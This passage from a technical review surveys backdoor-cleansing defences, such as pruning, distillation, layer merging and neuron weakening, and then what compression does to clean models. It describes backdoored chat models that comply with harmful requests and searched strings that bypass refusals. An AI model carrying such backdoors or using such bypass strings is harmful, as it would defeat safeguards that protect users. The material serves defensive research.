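The student that started with the backdoor ended up with a higher attack success rate than its teacher, unlike NAD's students in the original experiments. First training a new student on the clean images almost halved the attack success rate and lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. But these users trained their classifiers on separate labelled data, which could make up for weaknesses in the encoder.

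Starting the student with random weights evidently helps accuracy on some tasks and hurts it on others. With a teacher cleansed by Fine-Pruning, accuracy on German traffic signs was 75.4% when the student started as the backdoored encoder and 32.7% when it started with random weights. On house numbers, the student that started with random weights was 12.7 points more accurate. Han and colleagues expected such students to lose accuracy because they have had no earlier training.

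A defender can also randomise only part of the student. In *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, the student is a copy of the suspect ResNet-18 with about 20% of its weights replaced by random numbers. The replaced share rises from 1% in the first layers to 27% in the last blocks. The student then learns to match the original network's class probabilities on 2,500 clean images without labels. On CIFAR-10, this cut average attack success from 97.2% to 3.7% and clean accuracy from 92.7% to 91.6%. With 5,000 images, clean accuracy was 92.1%.

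Spreading the random weights evenly over the layers gave 91.4% accuracy, but concentrating the same number in the early layers gave only 86.3%. Early layers detect simple features such as edges, which the rest of the network depends on, and the student could not relearn them well from 2,500 images. Training the student on only the teacher's top choice for each image, instead of the teacher's full probabilities, lowered accuracy by another 1.1 points.

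## Compression-based cleansing of transformers and language models

Nearly all the experiments so far used convolutional image classifiers. Most language models and many newer image models are transformers, which process their input as a sequence of tokens (pieces of words or patches of an image). Each transformer layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block adds information from other tokens to each token's representation, using several attention heads that work in parallel. The feed-forward block then processes each token separately, usually with one fully connected layer that widens the representation and another that narrows it.

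A defender can prune whole attention heads, single neurons in the feed-forward blocks, or individual weights. The difficulty is knowing which ones to choose.

### Why the convolutional rules do not carry over

CLP scores a channel partly by the standard deviation that batch normalisation stores for it. Transformers generally use layer normalisation, which computes a new mean and standard deviation for every token and stores neither, so that part of the score is unavailable. ANP masks the scale and shift that batch normalisation gives each channel. Layer normalisation also has scales and shifts, but masking one changes an input to a whole block rather than the output of one neuron.

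Fine-Pruning prunes neurons with low average activation, which makes sense with ReLU because its output is never negative. Transformers often use smoother functions that can output negative numbers, so a neuron's large positive and negative outputs may cancel to an average near zero.

A backdoor in a classifier produces one wrong class, but in a chat model it can change an entire answer. Language models that write text also have no single measure of clean accuracy for the defender to watch while pruning.

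In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapted Fine-Pruning, ANP and CLP to models that answer questions about images. They planted six backdoors in LLaVA-1.5-7B by fine-tuning the small component that connects its image encoder to its language model. They compared the main directions in which the weights had changed with those from clean fine-tuning. Most directions were less than 30 degrees from their clean counterparts, but one was always more than 70 degrees away. Removing that direction cut attack success to zero.

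The adapted defences left in place at least 93% of the weight change along these directions, measured by its squared size. A direction usually combines many neurons, so deleting a few may hardly affect it. Yang and colleagues instead subtracted the direction itself, which left at most 17% of the change. They report that the models still captioned images and answered questions about them as well as before. However, the defender needs the component's weights from before the attack, which most of the other defences do not require.

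### Merging layers in a vision transformer

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Jandali and Koushanfar (2025), in *MergeGuard*, remove layers instead of neurons. Their method makes pairs of fully connected layers linear and then merges them, in three steps:

1. Give the activation function between the two layers an adjustable slope α for negative inputs. With α = 0 it is an ordinary ReLU, and with α = 1 it passes every number through unchanged.
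2. Fine-tune the network on clean images with the penalty (1 − α)² added to the loss, which pushes α towards 1.
3. Replace the two layers, with weights W₁ and W₂ and biases b₁ and b₂, by one layer with weights W₂W₁ and bias W₂b₁ + b₂.

If α has reached 1, the third step does not change the network's output, so any loss of accuracy must come from the second step, in which the network loses a nonlinearity and retrains on a small dataset. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues use similar adjustable versions of the smoother activation functions in transformers.

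The share of weights that merging saves is

compression ratio = 1 − (n_in × n_out) / (n_hidden × (n_in + n_out))

where n_in, n_hidden and n_out are the sizes of the input, the layer in between and the output. A negative ratio means that the merged layer is larger than the original pair.

| Input → hidden → output | Weights before | Weights after | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 → 3,072 → 768 | 4,718,592 | 589,824 | 0.875 |
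| 768 → 384 → 768 | 589,824 | 589,824 | 0 |
| 512 → 128 → 512 | 131,072 | 262,144 | −1 |

The first row has the dimensions of a feed-forward block in ViT-B/16, a common vision transformer. The last row is a bottleneck, which doubles in size when merged. Merging two convolutions with 3×3 kernels produces a 5×5 kernel, so with equal numbers of channels it replaces every 18 weights with 25. The method may therefore make a ResNet larger while removing its backdoor.

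Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues report that merging four pairs in ViT-B/16 reduced it from 85.8 to 73.4 million parameters, or by about 15%. The formula gives that reduction for three pairs and about 19% for four.

The experiments tested five backdoors on CIFAR-10 with 5% clean data. The table gives average clean accuracy, then attack success. Neural Cleanse, one of the comparison methods, reconstructs a likely trigger and uses it to repair the network.

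| Defence | PreAct-ResNet18 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% / 97.7% | 94.7% / 93.5% |
| Fine-tuning alone | 87.6% / 7.3% | 94.7% / 36.3% |
| Fine-Pruning | 91.4% / 33.8% | 83.8% / 51.8% |
| FT-SAM | 91.0% / 3.4% | 96.4% / 81.9% |
| Neural Cleanse | 88.3% / 39.8% | 96.8% / 25.8% |
| MergeGuard | 89.9% / 4.1% | 93.2% / 5.2% |

FT-SAM worked very well on the ResNet but hardly at all on the transformer. Fine-Pruning's low accuracy on the transformer comes from one network, the one with the Blended backdoor, where accuracy fell to 31.6%. MergeGuard was the only method that kept average attack success low on both architectures.

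MergeGuard's average accuracy loss of 1.5 points on the transformer is misleadingly small because the network with the SIG backdoor, which started at only 86.8% accuracy, gained 6.1 points. The other four networks lost an average of about 3.4 points, and two of them lost more than five, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of "negligible impact on accuracy". Fine-tuning alone lost 1.9 points on the same four networks, so roughly half of MergeGuard's loss there may come from retraining on little data.

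For each method, Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues chose the learning rate that reduced attack success most, which a defender could not do. They also tested ordinary performance only by accuracy on CIFAR-10. MergeGuard removes nonlinear steps that may be unnecessary for distinguishing ten classes but necessary for a task with hundreds of similar ones.

### Pruning attention heads

Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025), in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, tested six ways of pruning attention heads. Although the title refers to LLMs, their model was BERT, a small language model used here only to classify film reviews as positive or negative. An unusual sentence structure triggered one backdoor, and a biblical or poetic style triggered the other. Both triggers are spread over the whole sentence, so a defender cannot remove them by filtering out a suspicious word.

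In the gradient-based method, the defender fine-tunes the suspect model on clean reviews and measures how strongly the loss depends on each attention head's weights. She prunes the heads with the smallest gradients first, continuing until validation accuracy falls below 85%, and then restores the most important heads pruned in the last step. She then removes the same heads from the original suspect model and fine-tunes it. Other versions rank heads by their variance or uncertainty, or train a reinforcement-learning agent to choose which heads to prune.

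The next table lists clean accuracy first and label flip rate second. The label flip rate is the share of negative reviews containing the trigger that the model classifies as positive.

| Defence | Sentence-structure trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 91.9% / 41.7% | 92.3% / 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning, higher learning rate | 91.5% / 33.4% | 91.3% / 28.2% |
| Gradient-based pruning | 91.6% / 31.7% | 91.3% / 30.3% |
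| Reinforcement-learning pruning | 92.7% / 35.5% | 92.8% / 28.1% |
| Uncertainty-based pruning | 92.6% / 37.4% | 92.6% / 29.5% |

Pruning lowered accuracy by at most a point compared with fine-tuning alone, and two of the pruning methods were slightly more accurate. But pruning was little more effective against the backdoors than a higher learning rate. Some of the remaining flips may not be due to the backdoor, since rewriting a review as scripture could confuse a clean model too. Chapagain and colleagues give no flip rate for a clean model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

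Sentiment classification is also an easy test to pass after heavy pruning because it doesn't require factual recall, long answers or any language other than English. A model could lose much of its ability in all three without its score changing.

Some attention heads do contribute to backdoors. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that pruning heads whose attention the trigger redirected raised accuracy on triggered film reviews by up to 22 points. The paper presents this as an analysis, not a defence, because finding the heads in this way requires the trigger.

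Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, measured how cruder pruning affects factual knowledge. They pruned backdoored language models of various sizes and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The unpruned models scored about 58%. The backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests succeeded about 21% of the time before pruning. Removing half the attention heads reduced this to 10%, and removing half the feed-forward layers reduced it to 7%, but both lowered the MMLU score to between 43% and 45%. Removing half of all individual weights cut attack success to about 2% and the MMLU score to 30%, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing.

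Pruning was less effective against backdoors that made a model's answers sound negative. At 50% pruning, attack success fell from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss of knowledge. At 90%, the models scored at about chance level on MMLU, but measured attack success rose to between 61% and 81%. Hughes and colleagues conclude that this backdoor persists and sometimes grows stronger, but the language model that judged the answers may have misclassified some of the broken text as negative.

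### Weakening single neurons in chat models

A defender who can find something that acts like the trigger can prune far fewer neurons. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) is based on this idea and studies four attacks that make a chat model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Some fine-tune the model on poisoned data, and others edit its weights directly.

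The defence, which they call DeCNIP, uses 50 harmful and 100 ordinary requests:

1. Search for short strings of tokens that make the model process a harmful request as it would an ordinary one, and keep those that reliably get it to comply.
2. Record each feed-forward neuron's average activation on requests without a string (A_normal) and on harmful requests with one (A_trig).
3. Select neurons whose activation is positive in both cases and rises by more than η, provided the rise is also more than a fraction λ of A_normal. In two of the three weight matrices, also select neurons whose activation changes sign and moves by more than η.
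4. Multiply the selected neurons' weights by 0.1.

With η = 1 and λ = 0.25, a neuron that goes from 2.0 to 3.5 qualifies because it has risen by 1.5, or 75%. One that goes from 8.0 to 9.5 has also risen by 1.5, but that is only 19%, so the method leaves it unchanged. A neuron that goes from −0.4 to 0.9 qualifies under the second rule.

On average, Li and colleagues selected 0.1% of the neurons. They measured attack success on 712 harmful requests and ordinary ability with three tests. MT-Bench scores conversations from 1 to 10, HumanEval measures the share of short programming problems solved at the first attempt, and the Alpaca score rates answers to 2,000 everyday requests. The table averages the results over all four attacks and five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (two versions each of Llama and Qwen, and one of Gemma).

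| Defence | Attack success | MT-Bench | HumanEval | Alpaca score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 7.6 | 52.3% | 69.5% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 52.3% | 7.4 | 50.0% | 68.6% |
| Fine-tuning on safety data | 22.6% | 6.7 | 31.8% | 56.5% |
| Pruning designed for compression | 29.9% | 6.0 | 26.8% | 56.9% |
| Gradient-based head pruning | 31.1% | 3.8 | 15.6% | 69.7% |
| DeCNIP | 2.5% | 7.3 | 50.8% | 69.3% |

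DeCNIP removed almost all of the backdoor behaviour and lowered the MT-Bench score by about 5% and the HumanEval score by about 3%. It also reduced attack success on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 from 56.5% to 7.3%, but Li and colleagues give no ability scores for that model.

The fifth row shows results for the gradient-based method of Chapagain and colleagues, adapted to chat models. On BERT, the method had seemed to reduce clean accuracy very little. On the chat models, it removed more than two thirds of their programming ability and halved their MT-Bench score, but did not lower their Alpaca score. The pruning would have looked harmless if only the Alpaca score had been reported.

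The multiplier of 0.1 in the last step matters a great deal. Li and colleagues tried other multipliers on three models for one of the attacks. Each cell gives the HumanEval score, then attack success.

| Multiplier | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full removal) | 0.5% / 0.1% | 0.9% / 0.4% | 1.6% / 4.2% |
| 0.01 | 4.5% / 0.3% | 1.3% / 2.4% | 12.7% / 4.7% |
| 0.1 | 47.9% / 1.0% | 79.3% / 4.7% | 57.4% / 4.8% |
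| 0.25 | 48.5% / 1.8% | 79.5% / 41.7% | 59.1% / 8.6% |
| 1 (no change) | 48.9% / 86.5% | 81.0% / 78.5% | 60.4% / 26.5% |

Deleting about one neuron in a thousand destroyed the models' ability to program. The models depend on these neurons for ordinary work, so the neurons are evidently not backdoor neurons in the sense that Fine-Pruning assumed. Selecting by absolute change favours neurons with large activations, which may matter for almost any input. At a tenth of their strength, the selected neurons still support ordinary work, but the backdoor no longer functions.

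The strings the search finds are mostly gibberish and look nothing like the attacker's trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that similar searches never recovered the planted trigger and instead produced general-purpose strings that bypass a model's refusals. DeCNIP may therefore be weakening neurons that matter whenever a model stops refusing, whether or not it has a backdoor. The table shows that the defence still works on the attacker's own trigger. But the treated model might start refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, and none of the three ability tests is designed to detect that.

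The tests would also miss other kinds of damage, because they require little recall of obscure facts, do not focus on long documents, and are largely in English. The set-up also favours the defence in one respect, because Li and colleagues kept a string only if it worked at least 90% as well as the original trigger, a threshold that a real defender could not calculate.

### Learning from a small clean teacher

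Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, use a teacher much smaller than the student. The teacher is BERT, with 110 million parameters, which the defender downloads from a trusted source and fine-tunes on clean data. The student is a suspect language model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It trains on the same data with the loss

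loss = α · classification loss + β · output gap + γ · feature gap

The output gap measures how far the student's class probabilities differ from the teacher's. The feature gap is the squared distance between the two models' final internal representations, after an extra layer enlarges the teacher's to match the student's. The student learns through LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

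Zhao and colleagues used three student models, three backdoors and three classification tasks. The following table gives clean accuracy and then attack success for each task, averaged over the nine combinations of student and backdoor.

| Task | LoRA alone | Pruning and fine-tuning | Small clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 96.1% / 69.4% | 95.2% / 46.2% | 95.8% / 10.4% |
| Product reviews (CR) | 92.4% / 69.9% | 88.3% / 30.9% | 91.9% / 10.2% |
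| News topics (AG's News) | 92.8% / 92.2% | 92.3% / 59.4% | 91.8% / 19.3% |

The teacher's guidance lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.0 points compared with LoRA alone. On film reviews, three student models without a backdoor were on average 0.1 points more accurate with the teacher than without it, which is no real difference.

Most of the cleansing comes from matching features. When the backdoor's trigger was a fixed sentence, adding only the output gap to the classification loss left average attack success at 81%. Adding only the feature gap reduced it to 15% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. The full method reduced attack success to 10% and lowered accuracy by 0.9 points. Perhaps the teacher's probabilities add little because on clean text they mostly agree with the correct labels, which the student is already trained on.

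The defence also worked on two tasks beyond classification. On summaries of Chinese radiology reports, attack success fell from 95.6% to 0.2%, and on mathematical word problems it ended at about 3%. However, these tests cover only the task on which the student has just trained, so they would not show whether an 8-billion-parameter model that has learned to represent film reviews as BERT does can still recall facts, write a long answer or translate. LoRA leaves the original weights intact, so they should still contain both this knowledge and whatever the attacker planted in them.

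Zhao and colleagues also tested 4-bit quantisation together with fine-tuning, against a rare-word trigger in film reviews. Attack success on the three models was 7%, 19% and 75%. Fine-tuning alone left 7%, 17% and 81%, so quantisation seems to have contributed almost nothing. Li and colleagues also found that quantisation had a small effect in their tests.

### When compression activates a backdoor

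Quantisation or pruning can also activate a backdoor that was dormant in the original network. A defender who tests the full-size model, finds nothing and then compresses it may therefore deploy a working backdoor. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, designed a defence for image classifiers that works on both these and ordinary backdoors. The defender applies it before compression:

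1. She makes a copy of the network unlearn clean images, as in the first stage of RNP. The class that the copy then favours is probably the attacker's target.
2. She trains the original network so that, on clean images of other classes, the suspect class scores well below the best alternative. A trigger or a rounding error then has to shift the scores much further to change the answer.
3. She prunes the inputs to the final layer whose weights for the suspect class changed most in step 2, and fine-tunes what remains on all classes.

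With 1% clean data, the method reduced average attack success for nine ordinary backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks from 96.8% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy from 95.6% to 95.0%. For two backdoors that quantisation activates, attack success in the quantised networks fell from over 99% to below 0.5%, and accuracy fell by 0.5 and 1.9 points. For a backdoor that pruning activates, attack success fell from 100% to 1.5%, and the pruned network became 2.3 points more accurate. On a vision transformer, the method reduced accuracy by 1.8 points and left attack success at 0.9%.

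Step 2 stops training the network to recognise the suspect class, and accuracy on that class can fall to chance before step 3 restores it. Yang and colleagues report average accuracy in their main results, and that average would barely change if accuracy on this one class did not fully recover.

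## What compression does to models without backdoors

When a defence removes a backdoor and clean accuracy falls, it is hard to tell whether the compression caused the drop or whether the backdoor shared neurons with the normal task. In a network that never had a backdoor, any change must come from the compression and the training that goes with it. Engineers have compressed such networks since the 1990s, usually with plenty of data, but their results do not all agree.

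### Thirty networks at each level of pruning

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for losses that don't show up in average accuracy. They pruned image classifiers during training to 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% sparsity (the percentage of weights removed). They used magnitude pruning, which removes the weights closest to zero. Removed weights kept receiving updates, so they could return if they proved useful. They also quantised fully trained networks in three ways, one with 16-bit numbers and two with 8-bit integers.

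Two networks trained by the same recipe from different random starting points disagree on many images, so comparing one compressed network with one uncompressed network would confuse the effect of compression with chance. Hooker and colleagues therefore trained 30 networks for each level of compression and compared the groups, first by class and then by image.

For each class, they subtracted a network's overall accuracy from its accuracy on that class. They then tested whether the result differed between the compressed and uncompressed populations, and counted the class as affected if the p-value was 0.05 or less. For example, if pruning lowers overall accuracy by one point, a class that also loses one point doesn't count as affected, but a class that loses six points probably does.

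They called an image a pruning-identified exemplar (PIE) if the most common answer among the pruned networks differed from the most common answer among the uncompressed ones. For example, 22 of the 30 uncompressed networks might label a picture "canoe" and eight "paddle", while 13 of the pruned networks choose "canoe" and 17 "paddle". This picture is a PIE whichever label is correct, so the number of PIEs measures changed behaviour rather than lost accuracy.

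The table shows the results for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 50,000 test images.

| Networks | Accuracy | Classes affected | PIEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit | 76.7% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.1% | 144 | 2,193 |
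| 8-bit, fixed point | 76.5% | 119 | 2,093 |

At 70% sparsity, average accuracy fell by only 1.7 points, but accuracy on more than a third of the classes shifted relative to that average. Some of these classes gained, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain, so a minority of classes accounted for most of the lost accuracy.

The evidence is much weaker for light pruning. With 1,000 classes each tested at the 5% level, about 50 would appear affected by chance, and only 68 did at 30% pruning. Chance may also explain many of the PIEs. Storing weights as 16-bit numbers should hardly change a network's answers, yet the 16-bit networks produced more PIEs than 30% pruning did. On roughly 2,000 images, the vote is probably so close that a different set of 30 networks of any kind could change the winning label. If so, perhaps 3,000 of the 5,136 PIEs at 90% sparsity are due to pruning.

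Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantisation does less uneven harm than pruning, comparing the 119 classes affected by fixed-point quantisation with the 637 affected by 90% pruning. But the heavily pruned networks were also much less accurate. At the same average accuracy of 76.5%, 30% pruning affected fewer classes than fixed-point quantisation. Quantisation looks better when the methods are compared by size, because 8-bit weights take up a quarter of the memory of 32-bit ones, and pruning would have to remove about 75% of the weights to save as much.

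The effects were far smaller on CIFAR-10, the dataset used in most tests of backdoor removal. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, affected two of the ten classes and produced 216 PIEs among 10,000 images. Hooker and colleagues suspect that even the pruned network had enough weights for such a simple task.

### Hard images and rare classes

PIEs were difficult to classify even before compression. The uncompressed ImageNet networks correctly classified only 39.8% of the PIEs identified at 90% pruning, compared with 81.2% of the other images. To find out why, Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 images without knowing which were PIEs. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the PIEs and 9% of the other images. Several objects appeared in 59% of the PIEs and 40% of the others. The largest difference was in images that require distinguishing very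 similar classes, such as two kinds of crab. These images made up 44% of the PIEs and 9% of the others.

Some of these changes are real losses, such as confusing two kinds of crab, but others would hardly matter to a user. If a picture shows both a canoe and a paddle, a network that switches from one answer to the other may score lower on the test without having become worse.

Hooker and colleagues also report that PIEs over-represent attributes that are rare in the training data. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on rarity in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*. They pruned networks that detect chest diseases and skin lesions, using four pruning methods, two architectures and sparsities of up to 95%. The chest X-ray collection had 44,625 training images for its most common label and 88 for its rarest.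 With every method, rare classes generally lost a fifth of their score at a lower sparsity than common ones.

They suggest that a network learns a common disease from many examples and represents it redundantly, while recognition of a rare disease depends on fewer weights. A pruning rule that ranks all weights together is then more likely to remove weights needed to recognize the rare disease.

The drop in accuracy depended heavily on the method. SNIP, which keeps the weights that most affect the training loss, caused the smallest drop, and accuracy on some classes even improved when it removed a moderate share of the weights. However, Khalid and colleagues trained the networks after pruning with SNIP but did not retrain those pruned by magnitude, so the extra training may explain part of SNIP's advantage.

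Details of the pruning method can matter even more in small networks. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026) studies networks that detect attacks on internet-connected devices. It finds that most of the damage to individual classes comes from a layer-by-layer pruning rule that leaves the small input layer with too few weights. A different method avoids this damage. The smaller part that remains fits earlier theoretical work showing that pruning distorts accuracy across classes even when the training data are balanced.

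### Corrupted and unusual images

Pruning can also reduce accuracy more on images that differ from the training data. Hooker and colleagues tested their networks on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, fog and other corruptions to the ordinary test images. The last column gives the drop in accuracy as a share of the unpruned network's accuracy.

| Test images | Unpruned | 70% pruned | 90% pruned | Relative loss at 90% |
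|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7% | 75.0% | 72.6% | 5% |
| Changed brightness | 69.5% | 67.5% | 64.1% | 8% |
| Fog | 56.2% | 54.5% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.4% | 42.0% | 32.9% | 28% |
| Impulse noise | 42.2% | 37.9% | 25.3% | 40% |

At 90% sparsity, the network lost 4 points of accuracy on clean images and 17 on images with impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. At 70% sparsity, the loss was modestly larger on images with most types of corruption than on clean images.

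ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unaltered photographs that its creators chose because networks misclassify them. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered accuracy on this set from 0.89% to 0.36%. The relative loss of 60% exaggerates the change, which amounts to about 40 photographs. The share of photographs with the correct class among the network's five best guesses fell from 7.6% to 4.5%, which is better evidence of a real decline.

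Diffenderfer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2021), in *A Winning Hand*, argue that such losses come from the choice of pruning method and that compression can make networks more robust. They compared six methods on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version, CIFAR-10-C, with five architectures, sparsities from 50% to 95% and five runs of each combination. The methods fall into three groups:

- Traditional methods prune once after training and then fine-tune, or prune gradually during training, as Hooker and colleagues did.
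- Rewinding methods train the network, prune some weights, return either the surviving weights or the learning rate to an early stage, and train again. They repeat this until the network is sparse enough.
- Initialisation methods never train the weights. They search a large random network for a subset of weights that already performs well.

Traditional pruning made the networks less accurate on corrupted images, especially at high sparsity, which agrees with the earlier results. Rewinding moderately improved accuracy on corrupted images and kept or slightly improved clean accuracy. Initialisation methods gave the largest gains on corrupted images, sometimes with slightly lower clean accuracy, and worked best in networks that were large to begin with. Diffenderfer and colleagues also report 92.75% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a record at the time, but they used an ensemble of compressed networks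 trained on specially altered images, so the result can't be attributed to compression alone.

More recent results are less favourable. Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, pruned ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 once, reset the surviving weights to their initial values and trained them again. At 50% sparsity, accuracy on both clean and corrupted images was almost unchanged. At 80%, clean accuracy was 0.2 points lower, but accuracy on corrupted images fell from 65.7% to 64.1%. At 95%, accuracy fell by 1.2 points on clean images and 4.2 points on corrupted ones.

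Kim pruned in one step, whereas the rewinding methods that did well in *A Winning Hand* prune in many rounds. This cannot fully explain the different results, because in Kim's separate comparison at 80% sparsity, pruning in rounds also reduced accuracy on corrupted images, from 72.4% to 71.4%. The effect of pruning on robustness therefore seems to depend on the method and amount of pruning, and at moderate sparsity it may be small in either direction.

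### How pruning can raise clean accuracy

Pruning sometimes improves accuracy on ordinary test images too. Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) tried to explain why in *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*. They trained a network, then many times over removed the 20% of remaining weights closest to zero, reset the learning rate and trained again. Each cycle trains the network further as well as making it smaller.

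To separate the two effects, they also trained full-size networks for just as long without pruning, and narrower networks for the usual time. They repeated the experiment with random wrong labels on some of the training images. The table gives test accuracy for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at the best pruning level in each case.

| Network | Correct labels | 15% wrong | 30% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
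| Ordinary | 93.4% | 82.5% | 68.5% | 37.3% |
| Full size, trained longer | similar to pruned | 84.0% | 71.8% | 40.5% |
| Narrower | 93.3% | 85.7% | 82.6% | 73.2% |
| Pruned | 94.1% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 74.7% |

On data with the original labels, pruning raised accuracy by 0.7 points, but so did the extra training without pruning. A smaller network trained for the usual time showed no gain. The improvement on this data therefore came from the extra training.

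When many labels were wrong, removing weights helped a great deal and extra training only a little. Pruning acts as regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting the quirks of its training data. A full-size network can memorise each wrong label. When 15% of the labels were wrong, its average loss on the mislabelled images was 0.06, so it had learned the wrong labels almost perfectly. Pruning raised that loss to 3.28 but raised the loss on correctly labelled images only from 0.03 to 0.31.

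Reduced capacity may therefore explain both the gain on noisy data and the harm to unusual examples. A mislabelled picture of a cat and a correctly labelled picture of a very strange cat both differ from most images with the same label, and a network with few spare weights may fit neither. Jin and colleagues found that the training images whose loss changed most under pruning were often atypical, ambiguous or mislabelled, much like the PIEs. Whether pruning helps or hurts depends on whether most of these images are mislabelled or are valid rare cases.

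### What compression-based bounds prove

A separate line of theory uses compression to explain why networks with millions of weights generalise at all. In Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, the starting point is a trained network f and a simpler network g that imitates it. Here f is compressible with tolerance γ if, on every training example, each of g's output scores is within γ of f's. The theorem then states that, with high probability,

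test error of g ≤ margin error of f on the training set + O(√(q log r / m))

- q is the number of parameters in g.
- r is the number of values that each parameter can take.
- m is the number of training examples.
- The margin error is the share of training examples on which the correct class fails to beat every other class by more than γ.

The proof works by counting the possible versions of g. There are only r^q, and the fewer there are, the less likely one is to fit the training examples by luck. For a finite set of classifiers, a standard inequality limits the gap between training and test error to roughly √(q ln r / 2m).

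With 50,000 training images and 8-bit parameters (r = 256), that limit is about 7 percentage points for a network with 100 parameters and 24 points for one with 1,000. For the 11 million weights of ResNet-18, it is over 2,000 points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Compression makes the limit useful by greatly reducing the parameter count.

Arora and colleagues point out that their theorem covers the compressed network, not the original. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later extended this kind of bound to the original network.

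Both results limit how far test error can exceed training error. They don't imply that compressing a network raises its test accuracy, because the gap can be small even when accuracy is poor on both training and test data. A network compressed until it labels every image "airplane" has almost no gap on CIFAR-10, but it is right only 10% of the time. A network that can be compressed with little training error probably generalises well, but it was equally compressible before compression. The bounds still hold if compression lowers its test accuracy from 94% to 92%.

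The theorem is also of little use to a defender who can compare the two networks on only a few images. With m = 500 instead of 50,000, the limit for 100 parameters rises from 7 to 74 points.

### Language models

Recent studies of language models show the same problem with averages and often find larger losses. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared pruning, quantisation and distillation on many kinds of test. The table gives some of its scores for Llama-3.1-8B. MMLU is the multiple-choice exam that Hughes and colleagues used, GSM8K contains school-level mathematics problems, and IFBench measures how well a model follows instructions.

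| Version | MMLU | GSM8K | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.4% | 76.8% | 28.3% |
| 8-bit quantisation (SmoothQuant) | 58.8% | 73.1% | 27.3% |
| 4-bit quantisation (AWQ) | 61.2% | 73.3% | 28.3% |
| 50% pruned (SparseGPT) | 48.3% | 36.9% | 25.0% |
| 50% pruned (Wanda) | 40.6% | 19.5% | 20.7% |
| Half size, then distilled (Minitron-Width) | 58.0% | 51.6% | 12.7% |

Quantisation preserved most abilities, while pruning and distillation caused large losses in mathematics. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression largely preserves factual knowledge but harms reasoning. By their measure, the model pruned with Wanda kept 84% of its knowledge but only 40% of its reasoning.

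This contrast is partly due to the question format. Guessing gives about 25% on MMLU, so the original model scored about 36 points above chance and the Wanda version about 16, only 43% of the original's margin. The distilled model kept about 91% of that margin and 67% of the original's mathematics score, so for that model the contrast seems real.

Other researchers find that pruning easily damages factual knowledge. *LLMs can Compress LLMs* (2026) describes a benchmark on which pruned models lost much of their ability to answer factual questions at only 25–30% sparsity, although their perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, barely changed. Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, conclude that the number of weights matters more for knowledge than for reasoning. In their tests, pruning half the weights of a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model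 lowered its score on a mathematics competition from 65.6% to 23.3% and halved its score on questions it had to answer from memory. Quantisation to 4 bits changed the mathematics score by at most about two points.

It is less clear how far a model can safely be quantised. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, reports that 8-bit versions perform almost as well as the originals, but that 4-bit versions can do much worse on complex tasks.

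Compression can change individual answers even when overall accuracy hardly changes. In *Before the Flip*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) quantised a model that answers questions about images to 4 bits. This changed 265 of its 9,000 answers but barely affected its accuracy. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites an earlier study of quantised language models in which 5% to 13.6% of answers switched between correct and incorrect while accuracy fell by less than two points.

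The choice of score can also hide an almost total loss of ability. In *A Tilted Bowl Is Not a Slippery Slope* (2026), a small puzzle-solving network filled in 99.5% of maze cells correctly and solved 86.8% of whole mazes. After 25% pruning, it still got 86.4% of the cells right but solved no whole mazes. A distilled network with an eighth of the parameters had almost the same result. Long proofs and computer programs are like whole mazes in that one wrong step can spoil them.

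### What carries over to cleansing

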